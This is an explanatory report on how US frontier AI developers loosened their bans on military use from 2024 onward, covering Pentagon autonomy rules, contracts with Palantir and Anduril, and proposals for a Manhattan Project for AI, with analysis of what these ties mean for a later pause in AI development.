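# The integration of frontier AI developers into US defense since 2024, and what it means for a later pause

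## Frontier developers and the military before 2024

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, translate, program and interpret images. In the United States they are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. At the end of 2023 several of them, including Google and OpenAI, still had published rules against some or all military work. OpenAI deleted its ban in January 2024, and Google withdrew its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Since then the leading developers have signed contracts with the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) and put models on its classified networks.

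These ties matter beyond defense policy because they could make it harder for a company, a government or a group of states to pause AI development. Whether they do depends partly on what was in place before 2024: how the military gets access to a model, what the companies had refused to do, and what rules the Pentagon had set for itself.

### How a model reaches a military user

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers (its weights) that runs on banks of specialised chips. Before an analyst or a soldier can use one, someone has to host it on machines the Pentagon accepts, and someone has to sign a contract for it. When the developer does both itself, it sells directly to the Pentagon, often under an other transaction agreement (a contract outside the ordinary procurement rules), and its engineers help fit the model to military tasks.

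The military can also get a developer's models through a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run data centers that the government has cleared for secret work, and a military office that already rents computing there can add a model to its account much as a private firm would. The office then signs the cloud provider's terms, which might not include all of the developer's usage policy, the rules restricting what customers can do with its models.

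The model may also be one component of a contractor's product. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, sells software that brings sensor feeds, maps, reports and databases onto one screen. When such a product contains a language model, the model's developer supplies Palantir, and the officer who types a question is Palantir's customer. The routes are easy to combine, since Palantir's software can call a model hosted in Amazon's cloud.

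The Pentagon decides which AI tools it admits, whatever route they take. Its chief information officer issued an instruction on software development that took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers may not enter non-public information into a generative AI service unless the service runs on department systems and has the department's approval. For proprietary software, the supplier must also guarantee by contract that it will not share government data and prompts or use them to train outside models, and it must allow the department to audit use.

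A company can monitor, within its privacy rules, what customers do with a model on its own servers. Once a copy runs on a classified network, the company generally knows little about its use beyond what the customer or the contractor chooses to tell it. That copy would also keep working if a pause stopped the company from training new models.

### Project Maven and the first company bans

The first large dispute over AI companies' military work came in 2018, before today's language models existed. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, and Google supplied technology for analysing the footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of Google employees signed a petition in April asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned in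 May. Google then confirmed that it would let the contract lapse. It published a set of AI principles days later, according to the Associated Press article *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

In those principles Google named four areas in which it would not design or deploy AI:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
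- surveillance tools that breach international norms;
- anything built for a purpose at odds with human rights or the settled principles of international law.

The pledge was narrower than its reputation suggests. Its entry on overall harm allowed Google to proceed if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It is also unclear whether the entry on weapons would have covered Project Maven itself. Injury is not the principal purpose of software that identifies vehicles in a video, though one could fairly argue that the software facilitates injury when the video guides a strike. Google said that it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and that it was willing to adapt its approach over time. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won places on a Pentagon cloud contract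 under which the department could spend up to $9 billion, though it may spend far less.

In 2018, staff pressure led Google, a frontier developer, to give up its Project Maven defense contract within about two months. The project continued, and Palantir became one of its main contractors. This is evidence that a supplier could leave when the military had easy substitutes and the company had little at stake in the contract. It is weaker evidence about a company whose models are part of daily military work.

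OpenAI's ban was worded more broadly than Google's. Until January 2024, its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and its examples included weapons development and "military and warfare". Google's ban depended on a technology's purpose, but "military and warfare" covered a whole field of activity, so a reader could take it to exclude a logistics office as well as a missile program. Both bans shared a weakness as restraints, since each company could rewrite its own policy without outside approval.

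### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. The department first issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

It depends on the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. An autonomous system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on the aircraft its operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone that patrols an area and attacks any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model of tank does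 not count as a specific group.

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, despite a common belief that it does. Most autonomous weapons do, however, need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again from three before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

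At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the plan accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. They also check that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. By the second review, the builders must have demonstrated human control through testing and training, set up monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and shown that they can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms can restart the review process. This could matter a good deal for a weapon that uses a frontier model, since developers replace their models every few months.

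Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack by shooting at incoming materiel rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces statutory text that requires notice of such waivers.

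The directive also has limits that matter more for language models than for missiles. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* adds that the directive applies only to the Department of Defense, which leaves out the CIA, law enforcement and border control. A model that summarizes intercepted messages or drafts an operations plan falls outside it. A model that ranks possible targets for a human to choose from would, at most, form part of a semi-autonomous weapon and so avoid the senior review. Most of what frontier developers have sold to the military so far is of this kind.

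Critics have focused on the phrase about human judgment. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 revision, like the original, does not define "appropriate levels". The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the wording had not changed and that American diplomats had made it a centerpiece of their position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The phrase is loose enough to allow a great deal of automation, as a later revision of US targeting doctrine suggests. The Pentagon approved that revision in April 2026 without publishing it, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, quotes its forecast of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike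 targets on its own. Both statements are compatible with the directive, which is roughly the critics' complaint. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, traces part of the problem to disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for updating the definitions.

The directive requires program offices to follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI and its "responsible AI" strategy, which also includes six tenets from a 2021 memo. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether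 anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The review's director described the guidelines as a memo and not a department instruction. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so it cannot establish a rate of compliance. It does show that a program can get some way without paying much attention to the guidelines.

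The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, much as Google and OpenAI could rewrite their bans. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. A week after the order, the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn of the risks to US troops and allies from a rapid revision. He asked what would offset those risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. By then the developer Anthropic had sought contract terms ruling out two military uses of its models, surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth answered that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive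 is permissive enough that this would include a great many uses.

### Three kinds of pause

People who call for "a pause" in AI often don't say who would pause. This matters here because defense ties affect companies, governments and relations between states differently.

| Kind of pause | What it is | Who must act | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's pause | A company halts its own training or deployment by choice | The company's executives and board | That company only |
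| Ordered halt | A government makes a developer stop | Officials with the legal power to do so, or a legislature that creates one | Developers within that government's reach |
| Agreed pause | Two or more states accept a halt together, with some means of checking it | The governments, first with each other and then at home | Developers in every state that joins |

If several companies stop together and no government compels them, each has made a developer's pause, however closely they coordinate. A company that halts at a president's request, without any legal duty to do so, has also made a developer's pause. An agreed pause would normally require ordered halts, because a state that has promised a halt has to make its own companies comply.

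Other events resemble a pause but do not stop AI development. Google's exit from Project Maven ended one use of its technology but did not affect its AI research. Likewise, when a government stops buying from a developer, the developer remains free to train any model.

For a developer, pausing training also differs from pausing deployment. A company that stops training its next model can leave every existing customer with a working product, but withdrawing a model already in service will immediately affect a military customer that uses it.

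### The claim under test

The claim that defense ties entrench the acceleration of AI and make a later pause harder has three parts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, which also called for the update to Directive 3000.09, illustrates all three.

1. **Dependence.** Military users build their work around frontier models, and developers come to count on the revenue and standing that defense work brings. In the memorandum Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay" and to close the gap between what they have and what the public can buy. A government with that policy relies on a steady supply of new models as well as on the ones it has installed. A halt then costs the government capability and the developer a customer. (Trump also criticized dependence on single vendors and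 ordered agencies to buy from several, which would soften the loss of any one company but not a halt by all of them.)

2. **Legal leverage.** A supplier to the military is exposed to powers that an ordinary software company seldom meets. Trump instructed agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. He also told them to end contracts, subcontracts included, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. A developer that pulled a model out of military service on safety grounds would seem to come within that language. One that merely stopped training its next model would not, or not obviously. Behind the contracts stand wider powers, among them the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and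 prioritize orders needed for national defense.

3. **Race framing.** Once officials regard AI as a contest between states in which coming second is a grave security loss, any halt looks like a concession to the rival. The stated aim of the memorandum is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". On that view an ordered halt is self-inflicted harm, and an agreed pause means giving up a lead in exchange for a promise that may be hard to check.

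Each part of the argument is supposed to make stopping harder. Dependence and legal leverage most directly make it harder for a developer to pause, while the race framing makes governments less willing to order a halt or agree to a pause. Because the claim is that stopping becomes harder, not impossible, a single pause by a defense supplier would not refute it. It would be much weaker, however, if developers with deep military ties stopped as readily as those without, or if the same contracts and powers made it easier for a government to order a halt.

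## January 2024 to February 2025: developers drop or narrow their bans on military use

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their limits on military use. OpenAI and Google changed rules that applied to every customer, while Anthropic and Meta kept their general rules but made exceptions for selected governments. Outsiders can compare two versions of a public policy line by line, but they know only what the company tells them about an exception.

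### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

OpenAI replaced its usage policy on 10 January 2024 without announcing any change of stance on military work. It dropped the words "military and warfare" but told users not to harm themselves or others, giving developing or using weapons as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* reported the deletion that week, and The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* reproduced screenshots of both versions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) confirms the date in its changelog but mentions only clearer rules and more guidance for particular services.

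OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. Its spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, and he cited cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A fuller version of the statement, printed by Army Technology, shows that OpenAI had begun this work while its policy still barred military use. OpenAI said there that it was already helping DARPA secure open source software used in critical infrastructure, and that it had not been clear whether the old wording on "military" allowed this.

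Microsoft's cloud may also have given the military a way around OpenAI's old ban. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon was experimenting with OpenAI's models through that cloud as early as 2023.

In The Intercept, three outside experts criticized the change. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had flagged the risks of military use in a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers, thought OpenAI had put legality ahead of safety. She pointed out that much weapons and warfare work is lawful, and that using models that make things up could lead to imprecise operations and more civilian deaths. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, found the new wording vague and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce it. She also objected to the timing, given the use of AI for targeting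 in Gaza. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left OpenAI free to supply the systems around a weapon, such as command and control.

According to Felix, nobody, including the military, may use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property. This rule answers part of Khlaaf's objection but none of Suchman's, because much of an army's work involves no weapons in the narrow sense. Most of the early business turned out to be work of that kind.

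*OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that by the autumn the company had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy software quickly, in the hope of winning Pentagon work. In August, Microsoft and Palantir had also agreed to offer AI services, including GPT-4, to defense and intelligence agencies in classified environments. On 24 October, the day the White House released a national security memorandum on AI, OpenAI (2024) said that its product policy and national security teams reviewed each proposed national security use against the company's rules and a list of values. It said it might support logistics, translation, summarization and the study of civilian harm. It also argued that democracies should lead in AI, a reason for such work that it had not given in January.

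### Anthropic makes exceptions by contract

Anthropic began making exceptions to its general usage policy for government agencies in mid-2024. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, it said that it had written these exceptions into contracts with carefully selected agencies, allowing them to use its Claude models for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to act. Its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons stayed in force. Anthropic said the exceptions were meant to enable beneficial uses and to fit the contracts to governments' missions and legal powers.

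The examples are all defensive or humanitarian, but the permission covers a type of work, whatever its purpose. A commander could use the same analysis that warns a diplomat of troop movements to locate the troops. Much therefore depends on which agencies Anthropic selects. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists the criteria: whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards exist, how much independent and democratic oversight there is, and whether the agency will keep talking to Anthropic about how it uses the model. The page also names domestic surveillance among the uses that remain barred. The 2024 announcement did not, though it gave only examples of barred uses. Anthropic and the Pentagon would fall out over the limit on domestic surveillance and one other.

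Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier on its scale of how dangerous a model might be. Under that wording, extending the exceptions to a model in a higher tier would have required a new decision.

On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to give US intelligence and defense agencies access to Claude. Claude had been available in Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence agencies since mid-2024, and would now also run inside Palantir's AI platform, in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that systems at this level can hold information classified up to "secret", one step below "top secret". The companies said agencies would use Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns, review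 documents and support decisions under time pressure, with officials keeping the authority to decide.

Palantir brought the accreditation and the customers. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that firms that have mastered government contracting have a head start in this market, and Anthropic in effect gained that advantage by working with Palantir. The companies did not mention the usage restrictions in their press release, and Anthropic described them only in separate statements.

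### Meta opens Llama to US agencies

Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Meta's Llama models have weights that anyone can download and run. Their usage policy is a condition of the license, and Meta cannot enforce it by cutting off a user's access. The Meta *Use Policy* for Llama 3 barred use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", wording about as broad as OpenAI's old ban.

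In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama all the same. He named 14 partner companies, among them Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Amazon Web Services. Some of the uses were mundane, such as Oracle's, which was to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults sooner. Scale AI, a data company, was adapting Llama for plainly military work, helping national security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reports that Meta extended similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

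Clegg listed no uses that remained off limits to these agencies. He wrote that countries had a responsibility to deploy AI ethically and in line with international law, which leaves the judgment to the customer. Meta kept its general ban on military use and repeated it almost word for word in the 2025 license for Llama 4, so someone who read only the license would conclude that armies may not use the model.

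Clegg wrote that China and other competitors were racing to build their own open models, and that a single global standard for open source AI would probably emerge whether or not the United States took part. He argued that the standard should therefore be American. Others saw motives in Meta's own interests. Fortune (2024) connected the post with a dispute over the label "open source", which Clegg used 13 times just after the Open Source Initiative had issued a definition that Llama does not meet. Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* put the announcement in the context of reports that China's military had used Llama. Those reports also showed how little the ban on military use could do once the weights were public.

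### OpenAI joins Anduril

OpenAI went further on 4 December 2024, when it announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones, weapons and military software. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) described it as OpenAI's most significant push into defense up to then. In the press release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the companies said they would combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's hardware and software to detect, assess and respond to attacks from the air. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that they would also train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations. This would adapt the models to a military task, which goes beyond selling access to a general-purpose model.

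The deal was hard to reconcile with the rules OpenAI had kept. Six weeks earlier, the company had repeated that nobody may use its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. A system that shoots down incoming drones destroys property, and most people would call it a weapon. OpenAI's later policy, which took effect on 20 November 2026, allows for such systems by letting the company grant approved partners exceptions case by case. It otherwise still bars developing, procuring or using weapons, and it requires OpenAI's approval for any national security use.

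Some of OpenAI's staff objected within hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which draws on messages seen by the Washington Post, reports that employees asked for more openness and doubted that the company could confine the technology to drones and prevent its use against crewed aircraft. The press release gave some grounds for this doubt, because it listed "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats, though the work was to focus on unmanned ones. One employee thought the company was playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Others supported the deal.

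OpenAI's management answered that the work involved only defensive systems. Executives added that democratically elected governments needed the technology and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees replied that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company was proud to help protect people who risk their lives for the country.

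The argument about elected governments is a reason to supply them, but it doesn't resolve the question about crewed aircraft. Only contract terms or monitoring could do that, and the press release described neither. The Decoder also noted that Anduril was developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks, so a model trained on its data would be close to offensive uses.

In 2018 Google responded to a much larger staff revolt by letting its Project Maven contract lapse, whereas OpenAI's leaders defended their deal. Staff pressure is one of the few forces that could push a company into a developer's pause against its commercial interest. It wasn't enough to change OpenAI's decision, but a single argument on an internal forum is not enough evidence that staff pressure had weakened across the industry. Several senior people had already left OpenAI that year, but Lazzaro could not determine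 whether the company's military ambitions played any part.

### Google removes its pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google published new AI principles that omitted its earlier list of four areas it would not enter. *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, mentions neither weapons nor surveillance. The new principles commit the company to bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration.

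Google kept some of its tests for projects. It said that its work would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that it would assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. It would also consider whether a project needed custom development or only widely available technology. Both assessments came from the 2018 *AI Principles*, which applied the first to technologies that cause overall harm and listed the nature of the company's involvement among the things to consider in any project. Google had previously ruled out weapons without weighing benefits against risks, but after February 2025 it could assess a weapons project like any other.

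James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the two Google executives who explained the change, gave several reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. Governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks that companies could follow. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) highlighted the reason that attracted the most attention, which was that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. The first two reasons support updating a seven-year-old document, but they don't explain why a ban on weapons in particular had become out of date. That explanation rests mostly on the competition argument.

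### Testing the explanations against the dates

The deals with Palantir and Anduril changed no published rule. The table covers the four changes of policy.

| Date | Developer | Barred before | Still barred afterwards | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Weapons development; "military and warfare" | Developing or using weapons; injuring people; destroying property | Clearer rules; room for cybersecurity work with DARPA |
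| Mid-2024 | Anthropic | Uses restricted by the general policy, with no exception for foreign intelligence analysis | Design or use of weapons; disinformation; censorship; malicious cyber operations | Beneficial uses by selected agencies, fitted to their legal powers |
| November 2024 | Meta | Military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses | The same for other users; no list of limits for US agencies | Competition with China; an American open source standard |
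| 4 February 2025 | Google | Weapons; surveillance that breaches international norms; two broader categories of harm | No named field; a general commitment to international law and human rights | Global competition; democracies should lead; AI now in general use |

Money is the obvious explanation for these changes, but their timing is weak evidence for it, because the Pentagon wanted generative AI throughout the period. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Pentagon had identified more than 180 possible uses for the technology by late 2023. Lazzaro cites figures showing that by October 2024 it had 83 active contracts for such work, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. Money also explains some companies' decisions better than others. Meta gives Llama away and stood to gain users more than sales. Google had won a place on a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022 while its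 pledge was in force, so the pledge had ruled out certain projects but not the defense market as a whole. Even $60 million is a small sum to a company of Google's size. If defense work made developers dependent on the Pentagon, it had probably not done so by February 2025.

Pressure from competitors cannot explain OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI changed its rules before Meta, Anthropic or Google did. It is also a doubtful explanation for the November 2024 announcements by Meta and Anthropic. These came within days of each other, but Claude was already running on Palantir's platform by then, which would have taken more than a week to arrange. Competitive pressure is most plausible as an explanation for Google, which acted after the other three, though it did not mention them.

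Developers began loosening their rules before the White House memorandum of 24 October 2024, so the memorandum did not cause the first changes. OpenAI had deleted its ban nine months earlier, and Anthropic had written its exceptions by the summer. Sherwood News' *OpenAI strikes deal with Anduril to bring its AI to the battlefield* says the Biden administration set off a rush by clearing AI for national security use. The memorandum may have made companies readier to announce deals, since the Meta, Palantir and Anduril announcements all followed within six weeks.

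It is less clear what part rivalry with China played in these decisions. OpenAI did not mention it in January 2024, and neither did Anthropic when it announced its exceptions. The theme first appeared in October, when OpenAI wrote of democratic leadership. Clegg then named China explicitly, and Anduril announced its deal with the words "America needs to win", as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Google wrote of global competition, and Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic later spoke, in Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code*, of a contest with China for AI dominance. Executives may have had this rivalry in mind all along and mentioned it only once doing so was popular in Washington, or they may have found the reason after making the decision. By February 2025, three of the four companies had publicly justified their policies in terms of a race or of democratic leadership. A company that has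 argued this way will find it awkward to explain why it should pause while a rival carries on.

In 2026 OpenAI gave a different explanation, saying its approach had evolved because AI capabilities, safeguards and the global threat environment had changed. A source gave Axios' *Scoop* (2025) a similar reason for Anthropic's plan to widen its permissions again, to cyber operations with a human in the loop, saying the models had become more capable and reliable. This may well explain later changes, but it is a poor explanation for the January 2024 change. Two months earlier, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had said that most commercial systems were not mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles.

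The companies preferred to say that they wanted to shape how the military uses AI. OpenAI said in October 2024 that it wanted to help set norms. If this was the main motive, a company would probably keep firm limits, publish them and retain some way of supervising use. Anthropic fits that description best, and OpenAI fits it in part. Google removed limits that it could have offered as contract terms, and Meta cannot supervise a model that customers run themselves. Even for Anthropic, though, the public evidence does not show whether the company wanted to shape military use or to sell to the military on conditions, since both motives would produce the same contracts. The best evidence would be that a company had refused a lucrative use, but none of the announcements from these thirteen months mentions such a refusal.

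## June 2024 to November 2025: proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

While developers were loosening their rules on military use, some people in Silicon Valley and Washington argued that the government should organize the building of the most capable AI, rather than only buy developers' models. They took the Manhattan Project as their precedent. If the leading companies merged into one national effort, none of them could pause on its own, and the government would decide whether to stop.

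### What the original project involved

The Manhattan Project was the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the weapon. Industrial firms did much of the work under contract, but the bomb belonged to the government. The analogy with AI draws on the project's state control, secrecy, concentrated funding, focus on a single weapon, and fear that Nazi Germany would build it first.

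Congress as a whole and the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, but Soviet spies still obtained key information from it. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put its peak annual spending at 0.4% of US GDP. The same share today would be about $122 billion. They add that the project had a priority rating that forced suppliers to serve it ahead of other customers.

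The Manhattan Project's history also offers some evidence on whether such an effort can stop. Some of its scientists feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relates that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the test went ahead because calculations put the real risk lower. On that account, the project's leaders would have stopped if the risk had been above a certain level. But they did not stop when Germany, their rival, surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test.

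### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) would arrive by about 2030. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have its own project to build such AI. The leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

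Aschenbrenner did not expect literal nationalization, though he thought it possible. He compared the arrangement he expected to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagined a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government. He wanted more oversight than in the 1940s and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. After the most dangerous period, the companies would be free to develop civilian products, much as Boeing drew on its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

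His main argument was that no private company could keep Chinese intelligence from stealing a superintelligent model's weights, and that only the government could supply the vetting, surveillance and physical protection needed. He also thought that no chief executive should command something so powerful, and that competition could push every company to neglect safety just when AI was improving fastest. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, supports part of his concern about security but warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

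Aschenbrenner called his main claim a prediction, though he also argued that the government project was the only sane option. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such a prediction helps to bring about the dangerous world it describes, because it leads governments to see AI in terms of military force and deterrence. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits his essays with taking the idea of a national project mainstream, which is some evidence of his influence. It is harder to show that he made a race more likely, since he might only have seen early where officials were heading.

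He expected the government to move late, as it had with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about it in 1939, but the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. The absence of an AI project in 2025 is therefore not evidence against his forecast.

### The Commission's first recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on the security implications of economic relations with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published on 19 November 2024, was that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The USCC defined AGI as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. All 12 members approved the report.

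The Commission named two measures in particular:

- **Contracting authority.** Congress would give the executive branch broad powers, and money, to sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. A company with a long commitment can build for a government customer without waiting for each year's budget.
- **A priority rating.** The defense secretary would give items that AI development depends on a "DX" rating, the highest in the system through which the government applies the Defense Production Act. A supplier must fill DX orders before orders with a lower rating or none, so a chipmaker with a full order book would have to serve the AI program first.

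Neither measure would merge the companies or hand their models to the state. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (*US-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He argued that the Manhattan Project had also consisted of contracts with industry. But Aschenbrenner notes in *Situational Awareness* that companies which help make nuclear weapons are never allowed to own a finished one. The Commission's plan contained no such rule, so developers could presumably keep the AI they built.

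The two measures also include no condition for slowing down. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken accepted that there would be risks to confront but said he would rather the US government had the technology than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, was more worried about American complacency while China pulled ahead than about light regulation. Both adopted the race framing, treating the danger as a reason for the US to build AGI first.

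The journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare" on the day it appeared. Kuiken's account does not fully answer that criticism. He told his colleagues to assume that China's progress would surprise them, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. That is a reasonable precaution in military planning, but it makes stopping difficult to justify, because an official who assumes China has a hidden lead will not be reassured when no one finds one.

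### The Genesis Mission

By July 2025, according to Berg and Ho, the Department of Energy had repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project and indicated that it would use its powers to help such an effort succeed. The department has a stronger basis for the comparison than most agencies because it inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories.

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that put the Department of Energy in charge of the Genesis Mission. He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" in the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The White House instead named the Apollo program as the inspiration in its press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025). McKenzie (2025), a science policy reporter, found that members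 of the administration compared the program's scale to both.

What Trump ordered was a computing platform for scientific research. The energy secretary was to connect federal supercomputers, cloud services and datasets, train AI models on scientific data, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The Department of Energy (2025) described its aim as doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Trump set these deadlines, counted from the date of the order:

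| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 60 days | List at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, critical materials and fusion |
| 90 days | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 days | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days | Review laboratories that could run experiments under AI direction |
| 270 days | Seek to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge |

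The order does not set AGI or superintelligence as a goal, merge any developers, or give the government control of their models. Companies can join through research partnerships, for which the department must write rules on ownership, licensing and security.

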